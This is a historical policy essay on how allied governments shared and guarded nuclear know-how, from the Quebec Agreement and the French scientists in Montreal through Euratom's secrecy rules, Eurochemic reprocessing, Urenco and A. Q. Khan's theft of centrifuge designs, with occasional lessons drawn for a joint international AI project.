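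Britain also had to build its own plutonium works, at Windscale in northern England. It exploded its first bomb, a plutonium device like the one dropped on Nagasaki, off the Australian coast on October 3, 1952.

Fakley writes that the British program would have been very different without access, but neither Fakley nor the review of Cathcart's book estimates how much time it saved. A rough comparison shows why an estimate is difficult. The Americans tested a bomb two years and ten months after Groves took charge, while Britain took about five years and nine months after its formal decision, even though it already knew that the design worked.

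Money and urgency account for much of this difference. In late 1943 the Americans expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds that year. After the war, Britain no longer had to beat Germany to the bomb, and it was short of skilled people. Access to the project saved Britain some experiments and mistakes, but Britain still had to build its own plutonium plant.

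### Sharing again in 1958

The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 made the United States more willing to share. The next month, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design. Congress changed the law, and on July 3, 1958, the two governments signed a mutual defense agreement that let them again exchange nuclear information, technology and materials.

Fakley reports that when the British and Americans compared their work, they found it had developed in remarkably similar ways since the cut-off. He was a nuclear adviser at the British defense ministry, and Penney edited his article, so the account may reflect some pride. Still, Britain had tested both kinds of bomb by then, despite the American law. Because of that law, both allies had paid to solve many of the same problems.

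The *London Review of Books* doubts that the Americans would have shared their information if Britain had not shown that it could build a bomb without them. If so, American policy gave allies a reason to build their own bombs, because they could get the information only after showing they could do without it. But access also replaced part of Britain's national program, which critics of sharing might not expect. Britain never completed a ballistic missile to carry its bombs, and could buy American ones instead, first Polaris and later Trident.

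*British Nuclear Program* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) fairly describes the British bomb as both an offshoot of the American program and an independent project. Britain would probably have built a bomb whether or not the United States shared its work. It had started its own bomb project in 1941, before it worked at any American site, and it was planning plutonium production again before American law cut off its access. Wartime access made the bomb easier to build, and the later cut-off removed the chance that Britain would settle for a smaller program that depended on American help.

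### The French scientists in Montreal

France had no seat on the committee and no rights under the Quebec Agreement, but some of its scientists were already working on the project. Before the war, Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris had been among the leaders in research on chain reactions and had taken out patents. When France fell in June 1940, two of his colleagues, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to England with the French supply of heavy water. They joined the British project, part of which moved to Montreal at the end of 1942. The chemists Bertrand Goldschmidt and Jules Guéron and the physicist Pierre Auger also worked in Montreal.

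The British had hired these scientists as individuals, but they remained loyal to France. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt, 1986*, Goldschmidt recalls that three of them secretly met Charles de Gaulle when he came through Ottawa on July 11, 1944. In three minutes they told him about the new weapon and urged him to start atomic work in France as soon as possible. Goldschmidt admits that this broke their secrecy pledge. By contrast, University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* reports that the Canadian physicist Pierre Demers, who worked in the same laboratory, said at 101 that he had learned of the laboratory's connection with the bomb only after Hiroshima.

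Groves became alarmed after Halban visited Joliot in Paris in late 1944, because Joliot had joined the Communist Party. *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945* (Delime, 2022) describes the options Groves considered in memoranda of January 1945. Dismissing the four French scientists still in Montreal would keep them from learning more, but it would disrupt the Canadian work and might drive them toward the Soviet Union. If they stayed, they would have more knowledge to take home. If Joliot rejected an Allied offer to discuss French claims after the war, Groves wanted all four confined in Canada and forbidden to communicate with anyone, which he wrote "would be the only way to preserve security."

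British officials questioned whether his proposals were legal and did not want to antagonize France. In the end only Halban lost his post, and he had to stay in North America until the end of the year. The others kept working, and the committee wanted to extend their contracts partly to keep them away from Joliot. Keeping staff employed was one of the few ways to slow the spread of know-how they already had, but it inevitably meant that they learned more.

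The rules on what the French scientists could take home remained vague until after they had left. Kowarski later recalled that John Cockcroft, the British director in Montreal, forbade him to take written documents but did not count a few words in a pocket diary as a document. Guéron brought back a school notebook with more than a hundred pages on subjects such as the chemistry of uranium. In December 1945 Cockcroft wrote to both men that he expected them to be free to use their knowledge in France. He withdrew this at the end of January, and in February Anderson reminded them of their secrecy oath, but by then they had sailed for Europe.

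During Kowarski's last days in British service, Cockcroft sent him to inspect a British factory that made uranium metal. Kowarski took the visit as a discreet gift to France. His account dates from 1970, and he may have read more into the visit than Cockcroft intended, but Delime agrees that it had no other real purpose. The agreement between governments thus depended on Cockcroft, a laboratory director who thought it treated the French unfairly.

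France created its Atomic Energy Commission in October 1945, and the men from Montreal became the core of its staff. Kowarski had led the construction of ZEEP in Canada, which started up in September 1945 as the first reactor outside the United States. He then led the work on ZOE, the first French reactor, which started up in December 1948. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, a summary of Delime's thesis, adds that Goldschmidt had worked out a method for extracting plutonium in Montreal. He had studied plutonium with Seaborg in Chicago, where he learned some of the chemistry that the Americans later withheld from the British at Los Alamos.

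| Country | Position in the wartime project | First reactor | First bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ran the main sites | December 1942 | July 1945 |
| Canada | One seat on the committee | September 1945 | None |
| Britain | Signed the Quebec Agreement | 1947 | October 1952 |
| France | None; its scientists worked for Britain | December 1948 | February 1960 |

France had a reactor only about a year after Britain, although it had no right to any information. The much longer wait for a French bomb is weak evidence that France lacked knowledge. Joliot, who ran French science from 1945 to 1950, opposed nuclear weapons and lost his posts as the government began to consider building them, according to Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer*. Canada had a reactor, uranium and trained staff before Britain or France but never built a bomb. Access gave these countries the means to go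 further, but their governments made different decisions about weapons.

Goldschmidt believed that Allied secrecy forced France to work alone. He pointed to a November 1945 meeting where the American, British and Canadian leaders agreed to keep their knowledge secret and buy up the available uranium. But France had founded its atomic energy commission the month before, and its scientists had been pressing for a program since 1944. The secrecy may therefore explain why France worked alone, but not why it started a program. Goldschmidt also said that France could not have had an independent program without finding uranium on its own soil. If he was right, controlling uranium could have been a much stronger barrier than controlling knowledge.

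### Relying on another country's vetting

Goldschmidt's own career shows how a partner country can secure access for someone the host country has turned away. In 1941 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard wanted to hire him at Columbia University in New York, but the American authorities did not let them recruit any more foreigners. In July 1942 he joined the same team, which had moved to Chicago. He was still a French citizen, but he came as a representative of the British government, which had vouched for him.

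Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos as one of the 19 scientists in the British mission. The Americans relied on British vetting, so a British vetting mistake gave a Soviet spy access to American secrets. Groves's policy of compartmentalizing information did little to limit what Fuchs learned, since his job gave him legitimate access to some of the most sensitive work. He also took notes, despite the rule against it. The Soviet Union, which had no right to any of the project's results, tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain did.

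Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Montreal laboratory, was also passing secrets to the Soviets. On August 9, 1945, he gave his contact 160 micrograms of uranium-233, another material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it left for Moscow at once. His French colleagues Goldschmidt and Guéron had made the uranium by irradiating thorium in an American reactor at Oak Ridge and then processing it in Montreal. The stolen sample was about half of what Guéron was working with.

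These two spies had British clearance while Groves was considering whether to confine the French. Goldschmidt guessed that anger at the American refusal to share in 1943 had encouraged Nunn May, but Nunn May was a communist anyway.

Fuchs confessed to spying in early 1950. His confession confirmed American officials' fears that Britain could not be trusted and ended hopes of renewed cooperation for several years, so Penney's team suffered for a colleague's spying. Unless a joint project vets people itself, each member bears the risk that another member's vetting will fail. When European governments set up joint nuclear organizations in the late 1950s, they still left each country to vet its own nationals.

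## Euratom and Eurochemic

In 1957 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed a treaty in Rome that founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, to build up a nuclear power industry together. Unlike the wartime allies, they agreed that every government would receive the secrets that came out of their joint research, but they required much less sharing of the research each country did at home.

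By then, governments had become less secretive about civil nuclear work. Goldschmidt (1978), in *International Co-operation in the Nuclear Field Past, Present and Prospects*, dates the change to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the end of 1953 and a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. He writes that little in the civil field remained secret after that except ordinary trade secrets and uranium enrichment technology.

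France had already lost one nuclear partner by offering too little. In 1950 Norway had nearly finished a research reactor but had no uranium for it. Frédéric Joliot thought only France could help, because he did not know that the Netherlands had bought about ten tonnes of uranium in 1939 and hidden it during the war. He offered Norway uranium without the methods for purifying it and turning it into metal, and he wanted the reactor to count as a joint French and Norwegian project. Gunnar Randers, who was in charge of the reactor, refused these terms and soon reached an agreement with the Netherlands. France then offered to share much more information, but the United States advised against letting France join, and Britain purified the Dutch uranium instead.

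### Rights to the joint research

Under Article 12 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), member states, companies and individuals can get a non-exclusive license for any patent the Community owns, if they can make effective use of the invention. The Commission, which runs the Community from day to day, must also give them all the information they need to use it. If the two sides can't agree on payment and other terms, the applicant can ask the Court of Justice to set them, so the Commission can't deny a member access by demanding an impossible price.

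Article 13 covers unpatented results. The Commission must pass these on too, but it may require recipients to keep them confidential. If the Commission received information under restrictions, it must ensure that recipients comply with those restrictions.

Together the two articles amount to know-how access, which none of the four AI proposals provides for. But they cover only information that the Community acquires. For members' own research, the treaty relies mostly on persuasion. Under Article 14 the Commission tries to obtain useful information by amicable agreement, and under Article 15 it can act as a confidential go-between for members who want to exchange results.

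Patents are the main exception. Article 16 requires a member state to tell the Commission about any patent application on a specifically nuclear subject within three months of filing. If the applicant won't agree to share the contents, the Commission can still demand them, and the state must hand them over within 18 months of filing. Articles 17 to 23 also allow compulsory licenses, with full compensation, if the owner of an important invention doesn't meet a need the Commission has identified and has no good reason for refusing. But Article 16 doesn't cover work for which no one seeks a patent, so a national weapons program could keep its methods to itself.

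### A military secret under Article 24

Some of the Community's own results could harm a member's defense if they became public. Article 24 sets out how to handle them:

1. The Commission gives the result a provisional security grading.
2. It sends the result to all member states at once, and they protect it at that grading.
3. Each member has three months to say whether it wants to keep the grading, change it or declassify the result.
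4. When the three months are over, the highest grading that any member has requested applies.
5. The Council, which consists of ministers from the member governments, can change the grading or declassify the result at any time, but only unanimously.

Giving a result a security grading suspends the ordinary rights under Articles 12 and 13. The Commission may still send the result to a company through that company's government. Every member state may also still demand a license for a graded patent, for its own needs or those of a company on its territory, as long as the recipient follows the security rules.

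Suppose, as an invented example, that a Community laboratory in Italy finds an alloy in 1962 that allows much smaller reactors. The alloy would be useful for remote power stations and submarines. On March 1 the Commission grades the result Confidential, the second-lowest of four levels, and sends the report to all six governments. Italy, Belgium and Luxembourg ask to declassify it so that their companies can sell the alloy. West Germany and the Netherlands want to keep it Confidential, and France asks to raise it to Secret.

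On June 1 the alloy becomes Secret in all six countries, although five of them wanted a lower grading. If Italy asks the Council to lower the grading in 1965, France can block the change alone. But if France decides in 1965 that the alloy should be Top Secret, it needs the agreement of the other five. A single government can therefore raise the grading easily during the first three months, but not afterward, even if new research shows that the result is more dangerous than anyone thought.

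West Germany now wants a shipyard to use the alloy in a nuclear-powered cargo ship. If the Community has patented the alloy, West Germany can require the Commission to grant a license, and France can't stop it. France can also use the alloy in a submarine, because Article 24 restricts disclosure of the result, not a government's use of it. By the time France's request for a Secret grading takes effect, the other governments have had the report for three months under weaker protection than France wanted.

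Keeping the alloy secret costs France nothing. Under Article 27, a state that has an invention classified must compensate the patent applicant for the resulting damage, but the Community may not claim such compensation. A government therefore has to consider the expense of classifying a private company's invention, but not when it requests a high grading for a joint result. Article 26 also requires unanimous consent before anyone applies for a patent on such a result outside the member states, although a government that doesn't respond within six months is taken to have agreed.

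### Patents from a member's own laboratories

Article 25 gives the state of origin more control when the secret comes from a patent application filed there. That state chooses the security grading and says how long it will probably last. The Commission passes on what it receives to the other governments, which must protect it at the same level. But companies and joint undertakings (enterprises set up under the treaty) may receive it only if the state of origin consents. That state can also refuse to let others use the invention, but only for defense reasons.

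If the alloy had come from a French naval laboratory that applied for a patent in Paris, France could have kept it from the German shipyard. The West German government would still have learned that the application existed, and perhaps what was in it. Article 16 exempts applications that a member can't share because of an agreement with an outside country, so a member could accept American secrets without having to pass them to its European partners.

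| | Result of joint research (Article 24) | Secret patent application from a member (Article 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the grading | The Commission at first, then the member that asks for the highest | The state of origin |
| Which governments are informed | All members, at once | All members |
| How a company can receive it | Through its own government | Through its own government, if the state of origin consents |
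| Who can change the grading | The Council, unanimously | The Council, unanimously |

### Need-to-know for people and for governments

The Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958) lays down how members must protect these secrets. Its four gradings depend on how much harm unauthorized disclosure would do to the defense interests of one or more members:

- **Eura-Top Secret:** extremely serious consequences.
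- **Eura-Secret:** serious consequences.
- **Eura-Confidential:** harm.
- **Eura-Restricted:** some effect, but less need for protection than Confidential information.

Anyone reading a document graded above Restricted must have written authorization and clearly need the information for their duties. Security officers keep lists of the people entitled to access and must be able to name everyone who has consulted each Secret or Top Secret document. Top Secret documents are kept in cabinets with triple combination locks, and two people must accompany them abroad. Documents on research or production based on a secret document take the same grading, so a laboratory can't declassify a result by rewriting it as a new study.

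Each person's own country screens them under its own rules. If the person has lived in or has connections to another member state, that state must help with the investigation. When the candidate is a Community official, their own country sends its opinion to the Commission's Security Bureau. The Bureau must refuse authorization if the opinion is unfavorable, and may refuse for a serious reason even if it is favorable. A government can therefore keep one of its own citizens out of secret work at the Community even if the Commission wants to hire them.

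The Bureau has no such choice for people who work for a member state or a company. The responsible state screens them and grants the authorization, and the other members must recognize it. This exposes the other members to the kind of vetting mistake that let Klaus Fuchs into Los Alamos.

The Bureau can ask national authorities to check that people are following the rules, and can carry out checks with them if it considers this necessary. If a secret may have reached an unauthorized person, the Bureau or the national security authorities investigate, and the security authorities of all the members learn of any confirmed breach. Under Article 194 of the treaty, people must keep the secrets even after they leave their jobs. Each member treats a breach as an offense under its own secrecy laws and must prosecute suspects within its jurisdiction if another member or the Commission asks.

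All these rules applied need-to-know to individuals. A Belgian engineer had to show that they needed a secret report for their work, but the Belgian government received every secret joint result without giving a reason. Under the Quebec Agreement, by contrast, Britain as a country had to show that its scientists were working on the same part of the project.

Euratom's approach suits a group whose members trust one another and mainly fear outsiders. Sharing everything also makes it harder for one member to claim that the others are hiding results from it. But this approach does not protect against a member that wants to use a result for a national program. If a joint AI project followed Article 24, every member would immediately receive the details of any software flaw that the project's testers found, and even the highest security grading would not stop a member's intelligence service from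 exploiting the flaw.

### What members kept for themselves

It is unclear how often the Commission used Article 24. There seems to be no published count of the results it graded or of disputes over gradings. The category has survived in law, though that does not show that it was used much. The European Commission's *Commission proposal on security measures applicable to classified information* (1992) left Regulation No 3 in place. In 2022, the Commission proposed common rules on information security for all EU institutions, and the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* (2022) again excludes Euratom's classified information.

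The joint research may have produced few results worth classifying. According to Goldschmidt, countries with small nuclear programs wanted the Community's research center to work on many subjects, while France and others wanted it to concentrate on work that was too risky or expensive to do alone. At the beginning of the 1970s they settled on subjects mainly of public interest, such as reactor safety and waste. Such research is useful to every country with a reactor but would rarely help anyone make a bomb.

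France kept its military work outside Euratom. The European Parliament study *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (O'Driscoll, Lake and Lodge, 2002) describes how Jean Monnet, the French official who had proposed the Community, campaigned for it to be strictly civil. He wanted it to own all the members' nuclear fuel and France to give up the right to make nuclear weapons. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make them on its own soil, so this would have put the two countries on an equal footing. But French politicians feared that without nuclear weapons France would no longer be a great power. The final treaty lets Euratom inspect civil nuclear material, but Article 84 exempts material meant for defense.

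Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian politician who led the preparatory talks, thought France could use its own uranium for weapons and the Community's for power stations. Euratom could then have freed French uranium for bombs even if France never diverted Community fuel. A joint AI project could have the same effect if it met a member's civilian needs and the member then moved its own chips to military work.

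There is little reason to think that Euratom started the French bomb program, though. France's nuclear work was already moving from experiments to industrial production in 1952, and it had a military purpose before the negotiations began. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, less than three years after the treaty was signed. The negotiators had to decide whether to accept an existing national program, and they probably could not have kept France in the Community without doing so.

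Britain, which had more nuclear experience than any of the six, took part in the early talks but withdrew in November 1955. It argued that its civil and military programs were too closely linked for it to join. It also feared that the other members, which would have welcomed generous access to its knowledge, would ask for more expertise and materials than it could supply without damaging its own program. Britain preferred a looser arrangement in which it could choose its partners and decide what to contribute.

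France had a similar concern. Its atomic energy commission expected to bear much of the cost of a joint program because France had by far the largest nuclear industry of the six. In June 1955 the French foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, supported a Euratom that would have no power to pool information or coordinate national policies. France did want help with an enrichment plant, which it had trouble building alone, but the six did not agree on a joint plant. France went ahead with its own, and European governments shared enrichment only later, through Urenco and Eurodif.

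West Germany was behind France in nuclear technology but did not necessarily see Euratom as the best way to catch up. German businesses expected more from working with the United States. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, suspected that France wanted to capture the growing German nuclear industry. The economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, objected to giving a European agency a monopoly on nuclear fuel. Chancellor Adenauer overruled them because he wanted European integration, and because France was more likely to accept a common market if it also got Euratom. West Germany therefore joined largely for political reasons rather than for access to nuclear research.

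After Euratom was founded, its members continued to favor their own industries. In 1968 the Commission complained that they had reserved research money and public contracts for domestic companies, and their electricity companies ordered only from domestic suppliers. By then cheap oil had removed the fear of an energy shortage, which had made a joint program seem urgent. According to the European Parliament study, commentators agree that Euratom stopped being an effective force in 1967.

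The rules on access may have added to this. Governments had to share promising ideas developed in a Community laboratory with the five other members, but could keep those they developed at home. But France and West Germany disagreed about how much the state should run the industry, and each wanted contracts for its own companies, so they would probably have kept much of their best work at home under almost any rules on information.

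### Thirteen countries learn to extract plutonium

Eurochemic, a company set up by a larger group of European governments, shared reprocessing technology, which is much more directly connected to weapons. When a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. Reprocessing uses chemicals to separate the plutonium and the unused uranium from the radioactive waste in the spent fuel. The plutonium and uranium can both go into new fuel, but plutonium can also form the core of a bomb. According to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, the usual reprocessing method was first developed to make plutonium for weapons.

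The governments signed the Eurochemic convention in December 1957, and the company came into existence in July 1959 after they ratified it, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*. Eurochemic was a project of the European Nuclear Energy Agency, which had more members than Euratom. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) counts thirteen founding governments. *Eurochemic*, a brochure by Belgoprocess, the company that later took over the site, counts twelve and says that Spain joined in 1959. The other twelve were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey.

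Only France among these thirteen already had experience with reprocessing, but the founders wanted all the members to learn it. Training specialists was one of the company's official purposes, along with research and industrial work, and everything it did was supposed to serve the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Goldschmidt recalls that sharing the technology seemed highly desirable at the time and caused no political difficulties. By 1978, when he wrote this, governments considered plutonium extraction one of the most sensitive nuclear technologies, but Eurochemic had already taught it to specialists from all its member countries.

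Eurochemic built its plant near Mol in Belgium. About a hundred young specialists from the member countries worked on it, and when the plant opened in July 1966 it had 378 employees of thirteen nationalities. The company then spent two years training staff and finishing the installation. Contractors from several member countries built different parts of the plant and so learned how to construct one. Many of the early employees later held important posts in nuclear companies and international organizations.

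Eurochemic gave participating countries access to know-how through staff and contracts. They had much more access than the British mission at Los Alamos, whose members the Americans had kept away from plutonium preparation. People from thirteen countries helped design, build and run the Eurochemic plant, which separated 677 kilograms of plutonium, far more than a bomb needs. The plant also recovered 1,363 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel.

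### Competition from national plants

Eurochemic was a technical success, but it lost money. The members first set aside $21.4 million to build the plant and later had to raise this to $35.75 million. The company's rules did not oblige shareholders to pay their part of the increase or of the later annual losses. Goldschmidt names this as one of three main reasons for the economic failure, because shareholders who stopped paying still received the technical information. Each could therefore save money by letting the others pay, without losing the main benefit of membership.

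A joint AI project could avoid this mistake by withholding new information from members that have not paid, though that would work only while members still needed information they had not yet received.

The other two reasons Goldschmidt gives are the plant's size and a slump in the reprocessing market. The plant was too large for an experiment and too small to be a competitive business. He puts its capacity at 100 tonnes of fuel a year, while Belgoprocess gives a maximum of 60. The plant processed about 212 tonnes in total, or roughly 35 tonnes a year counting from 1968, when regular operation began, to 1974. That is less than 60 percent of even the lower capacity figure.

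Running a reprocessing plant below capacity is expensive. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 1975* (1976), which approved an agreement between the French, British and German reprocessing companies, estimated that about 80 percent of a plant's costs at full capacity were fixed. On that figure, each tonne costs about 1.53 times as much to reprocess at 60 percent of capacity as at full capacity (0.8 / 0.6 + 0.2). The Commission also estimated that a plant with five times the capacity took less than twice the capital to build, so each tonne of capacity cost less than 40 percent as much.

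These figures make a strong case for one large joint plant, but several members wanted their own. Soon after Eurochemic opened, France and West Germany, which together with Belgium owned more than half of the shares, left to develop industrial reprocessing themselves, according to Belgoprocess. By the end of the 1960s Europe had more reprocessing capacity than it needed. At the end of 1975 the Commission listed these plants for oxide fuel, the kind that most new reactors used:

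| Plant | Capacity in tonnes a year | Position at the end of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurochemic, Belgium | About 70 | Shut down, with a larger replacement under discussion |
| Karlsruhe, West Germany | 40 | In operation |
| Eurex I, Italy | About 25 | Pilot plant for new processes |
| La Hague, France | 800 | Due to open in stages from 1976 to 1978 |
| Windscale, Britain | About 800 | Due to open in 1982 |
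| New West German plant | 1,500 | Expected from 1984 |

Governments wanted national plants because they saw reprocessing as a critical part of their fuel supply and wanted to be sure of having enough capacity. They also wanted to master the technology so that they could deal with dangerous waste and save uranium. Price was not the reason, as the Commission put reprocessing at less than 3 percent of the cost of electricity from a nuclear power station. In most countries public authorities controlled the electricity companies, which were the only customers, and this made it easier to build for the national market. A share in a small foreign plant met none of the governments' aims very well.

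Eurochemic's board decided to shut the plant down at the end of June 1974, though the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency dates the end of operations to 1975. The timing was unfortunate because the Commission expected European demand for reprocessing to grow from about 135 tonnes in 1975 to about 800 in 1980. By 1978, Goldschmidt was describing an alarming shortage of capacity.

Meanwhile, the countries with the largest reprocessing plans had started sharing know-how among themselves. In 1971 the French, British and German reprocessing companies agreed to exchange it and to form United Reprocessors, a joint company that would sell their services, divide the work between their plants and coordinate new investment. The European Commission accepted this partly because the German partner had to be sure of having the technology when it came to build its large plant. After more than a decade of Eurochemic,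 West Germany apparently still wanted French and British help to build on an industrial scale. Eurochemic had given its members valuable knowledge, but its plant was too small for them to learn everything they needed to run a large one.

### What the members built afterward

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* praises the company as a training ground but concludes that it failed to bring about a joint industrial policy. Eurochemic may even have made national plants easier to build by giving West Germany and Italy trained people. How much it helped them is uncertain, because both countries also did their own research. France, which built the largest plant of any member, already knew how to reprocess fuel before Eurochemic existed.

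Most of Eurochemic's thirteen members did not turn their knowledge of reprocessing into a lasting industry. NTI names France, Japan, Britain and India as countries that use the standard method, and of these only France belonged to Eurochemic. Reprocessing plants are expensive and make little sense for a country with few reactors, so cost probably held members back more than lack of know-how.

A government interested in weapons could have used its trained chemists without building an industry, so the lack of plants today does not prove that the training was harmless. Goldschmidt mentions no weapons program that drew on Eurochemic. This is weak evidence that none did, because he had been director of international relations at the French atomic energy commission and was writing in favor of cooperation.

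The plant itself stayed with the host country, Belgium. More than 190 employees maintained it for ten years in case it reopened. In 1978 the Belgian government agreed in principle to take it over for domestic use. Goldschmidt found this paradoxical at a time when other governments wanted to put such plants under international management. Belgium would have had a complete reprocessing plant that twelve other countries had helped to pay for. The government took possession in the 1980s but decided in 1985 not to restart the plant, and began dismantling it a few years later.

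## Urenco and Eurodif

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to about 3.5 percent for most power reactors. The same process can continue to about 93 percent, the usual level for a nuclear weapon.

In 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, convened an expert group. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), states that starting from reactor fuel saves more than half of the enrichment work that a bomb requires. A country that receives only fuel is therefore closer to a weapon than one with natural uranium, though it still needs an enrichment plant to enrich the fuel further.

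In the early 1970s, European governments set up two uranium enrichment companies, Urenco and Eurodif. Urenco's three members pooled their enrichment know-how. Eurodif supplied its members with enriched uranium, but France kept the most sensitive technology to itself.

Both companies grew out of a wish to depend less on the United States for fuel. In 1971 the United States offered an alternative, according to *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Scheinman 2004, first published in 1981). It would transfer gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, to a multinational group that agreed to inspections and did not compete directly with American plants. But until the group committed to building a plant, the United States would withhold classified information, including what the group needed to judge whether the plant made economic sense.

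The Europeans refused. According to Scheinman, they objected to committing before they knew what they would get, not to sharing the technology with one another. In 1974 the United States stopped requiring this advance commitment and offered to discuss a newer method as well. By then Urenco was under way and Eurodif was starting, and few governments were interested. A joint AI project could make the same mistake if it asked governments to pay for a model before showing them what the model can do.

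### What Urenco's members shared

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each worked on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium with much less electricity than diffusion. On March 4, 1970, they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop and use them together. The full text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

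Under the Treaty of Almelo, the three countries shared know-how through jointly owned companies, which became Urenco. Each government had to ensure that Urenco received a free license to the patents and know-how its country already had. Three evaluators, one from each country, would judge how much each country's earlier inventions had contributed to the first joint plant design, and Urenco would pay royalties accordingly. The royalties gave the country with the best technology a reason to share it.

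Inventions from the joint research belonged to Urenco, which licensed them free of charge for the joint work. Other firms in the three countries could buy licenses on reasonable terms for any purpose except enriching uranium by centrifuge. For example, they could use a new material or measuring technique in their own products, but not in a rival centrifuge plant.

The treaty also barred members from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wanted to fund new centrifuge research for commercial use had to offer the work to Urenco first and wait four months. If Urenco declined, the government could go ahead, but it then had to offer Urenco the results and wait another four months before using them.

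These limits covered only commercial work, so the treaty dealt with weapons separately. The three governments promised that nothing from the partnership would help any country without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to get them. Britain already had nuclear weapons, but two other clauses restricted it. Urenco could not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and no member could use the others' information outside the partnership without their consent.

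Urenco's members also had a strong claim to the product. Urenco had to do its best to fill every order from customers in the three countries. If an order required a new plant that the other partners did not want to pay for, Urenco still had to fill the order as long as the customer's country covered the shortfall.

A member could leave after ten years by giving one year's notice. Its promises on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection would stay in force until the governments agreed on replacements. That was probably as much as a treaty could do, since the departing country's engineers would still know how to build centrifuges.

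### The Joint Committee

A Joint Committee supervised the partnership. Each government had one representative and one vote, and every decision had to be unanimous. The committee approved the sites of major plants and could give Urenco binding orders. It also decided whether information, licenses, equipment or materials could leave the three countries, so each government could veto the spread of technology that all three had developed.

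In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil uranium that Urenco had enriched. International inspectors would check the material, but the contract did not restrict what Brazil did with the plutonium in the spent fuel. The Dutch government thought these terms were too weak and used its position in Urenco to press for stricter ones. West Germany eventually had to renegotiate, and Brazil agreed to place the plutonium under an acceptable international storage system. Scheinman sees this as evidence that a multinational company can strengthen controls on proliferation, and adds that the dispute did not disrupt Urenco's plants.

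The members pooled less than they had planned. They meant to develop a single centrifuge, but each had already invested heavily in its own design and would not give it up. In 1974 they agreed that each could continue with its own, though all three kept equal access to new developments. They had also intended to own every plant equally, but by the mid-1970s the host country held two thirds of a new plant, and by 1981 it held 90 percent. The unanimity rule stayed in place even as the host countries' shares grew.

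### Who guarded the secrets

A document kept the security grading given by the member country it came from, and the receiving country could not lower it without permission. The committee set gradings for the results of the joint work under a common policy, whereas in Euratom the highest grading requested by any member applied.

Each government handled the day-to-day protection of secrets. It had to treat shared secrets at least as strictly as its own and meet agreed minimum standards, and the committee could ask each government's security agency for reports. Visitors from another member country needed clearance at home and written accreditation in advance. If a secret leaked, the country where it happened had to inform the country of origin or the committee, and it alone could investigate and prosecute. The other countries could send it evidence and learn the outcome.

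The protection of German secrets in the Netherlands therefore depended entirely on the Dutch. The Netherlands had the same interest in protecting its own secrets, which may be why the partners thought this was enough.

### How Khan obtained the designs

In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. FDO was a subcontractor of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch company in the partnership. Khan had only a limited security clearance, but he could visit the plant at Almelo and see documents there. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch.

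Dutch officials became suspicious, and in 1975 FDO moved him to less sensitive work. In December he left for Pakistan and did not come back. He had obtained designs of Dutch and German centrifuges, and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

Khan's clearance was a weak point, but its limits would have kept him away from the German designs if anyone had enforced them. People at Almelo let him into areas and gave him documents that his clearance did not cover. The main fault was poor supervision of subcontractors. FDO needed a metallurgist who could read German, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland needed a translation, and neither made sure he was cleared to see what he was translating.

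The treaty made this kind of mistake easier to overlook. Its security annex had detailed rules for visitors from partner countries, but Khan worked for a Dutch company, so Dutch procedures applied to him. West Germany had no say in whether a Pakistani citizen at an Amsterdam firm could read German designs.

In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium, so a prison sentence in the Netherlands would have made little difference.

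Pakistan gained working designs and a list of suppliers, which probably saved it years of research. The government had decided to seek a bomb before Khan became involved, after losing a war with India in 1971, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the matter more urgent. But enrichment gave Pakistan a second route to a bomb when other countries were trying to stop it from buying a reprocessing plant. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

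Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to other countries, including Libya and Iran. Scheinman mentions these sales in his 2004 introduction as one reason why the spread of enrichment had become more urgent. By 2005, according to the IAEA group, designs of early production centrifuges were available on the internet. Advanced designs that worked reliably at a reasonable cost were not available, and the group thought nobody could reproduce some 20 years of experience in just a few years. This difficulty protected Urenco's business more than it prevented proliferation, because a government that wants a few bombs can accept expensive and unreliable machines.

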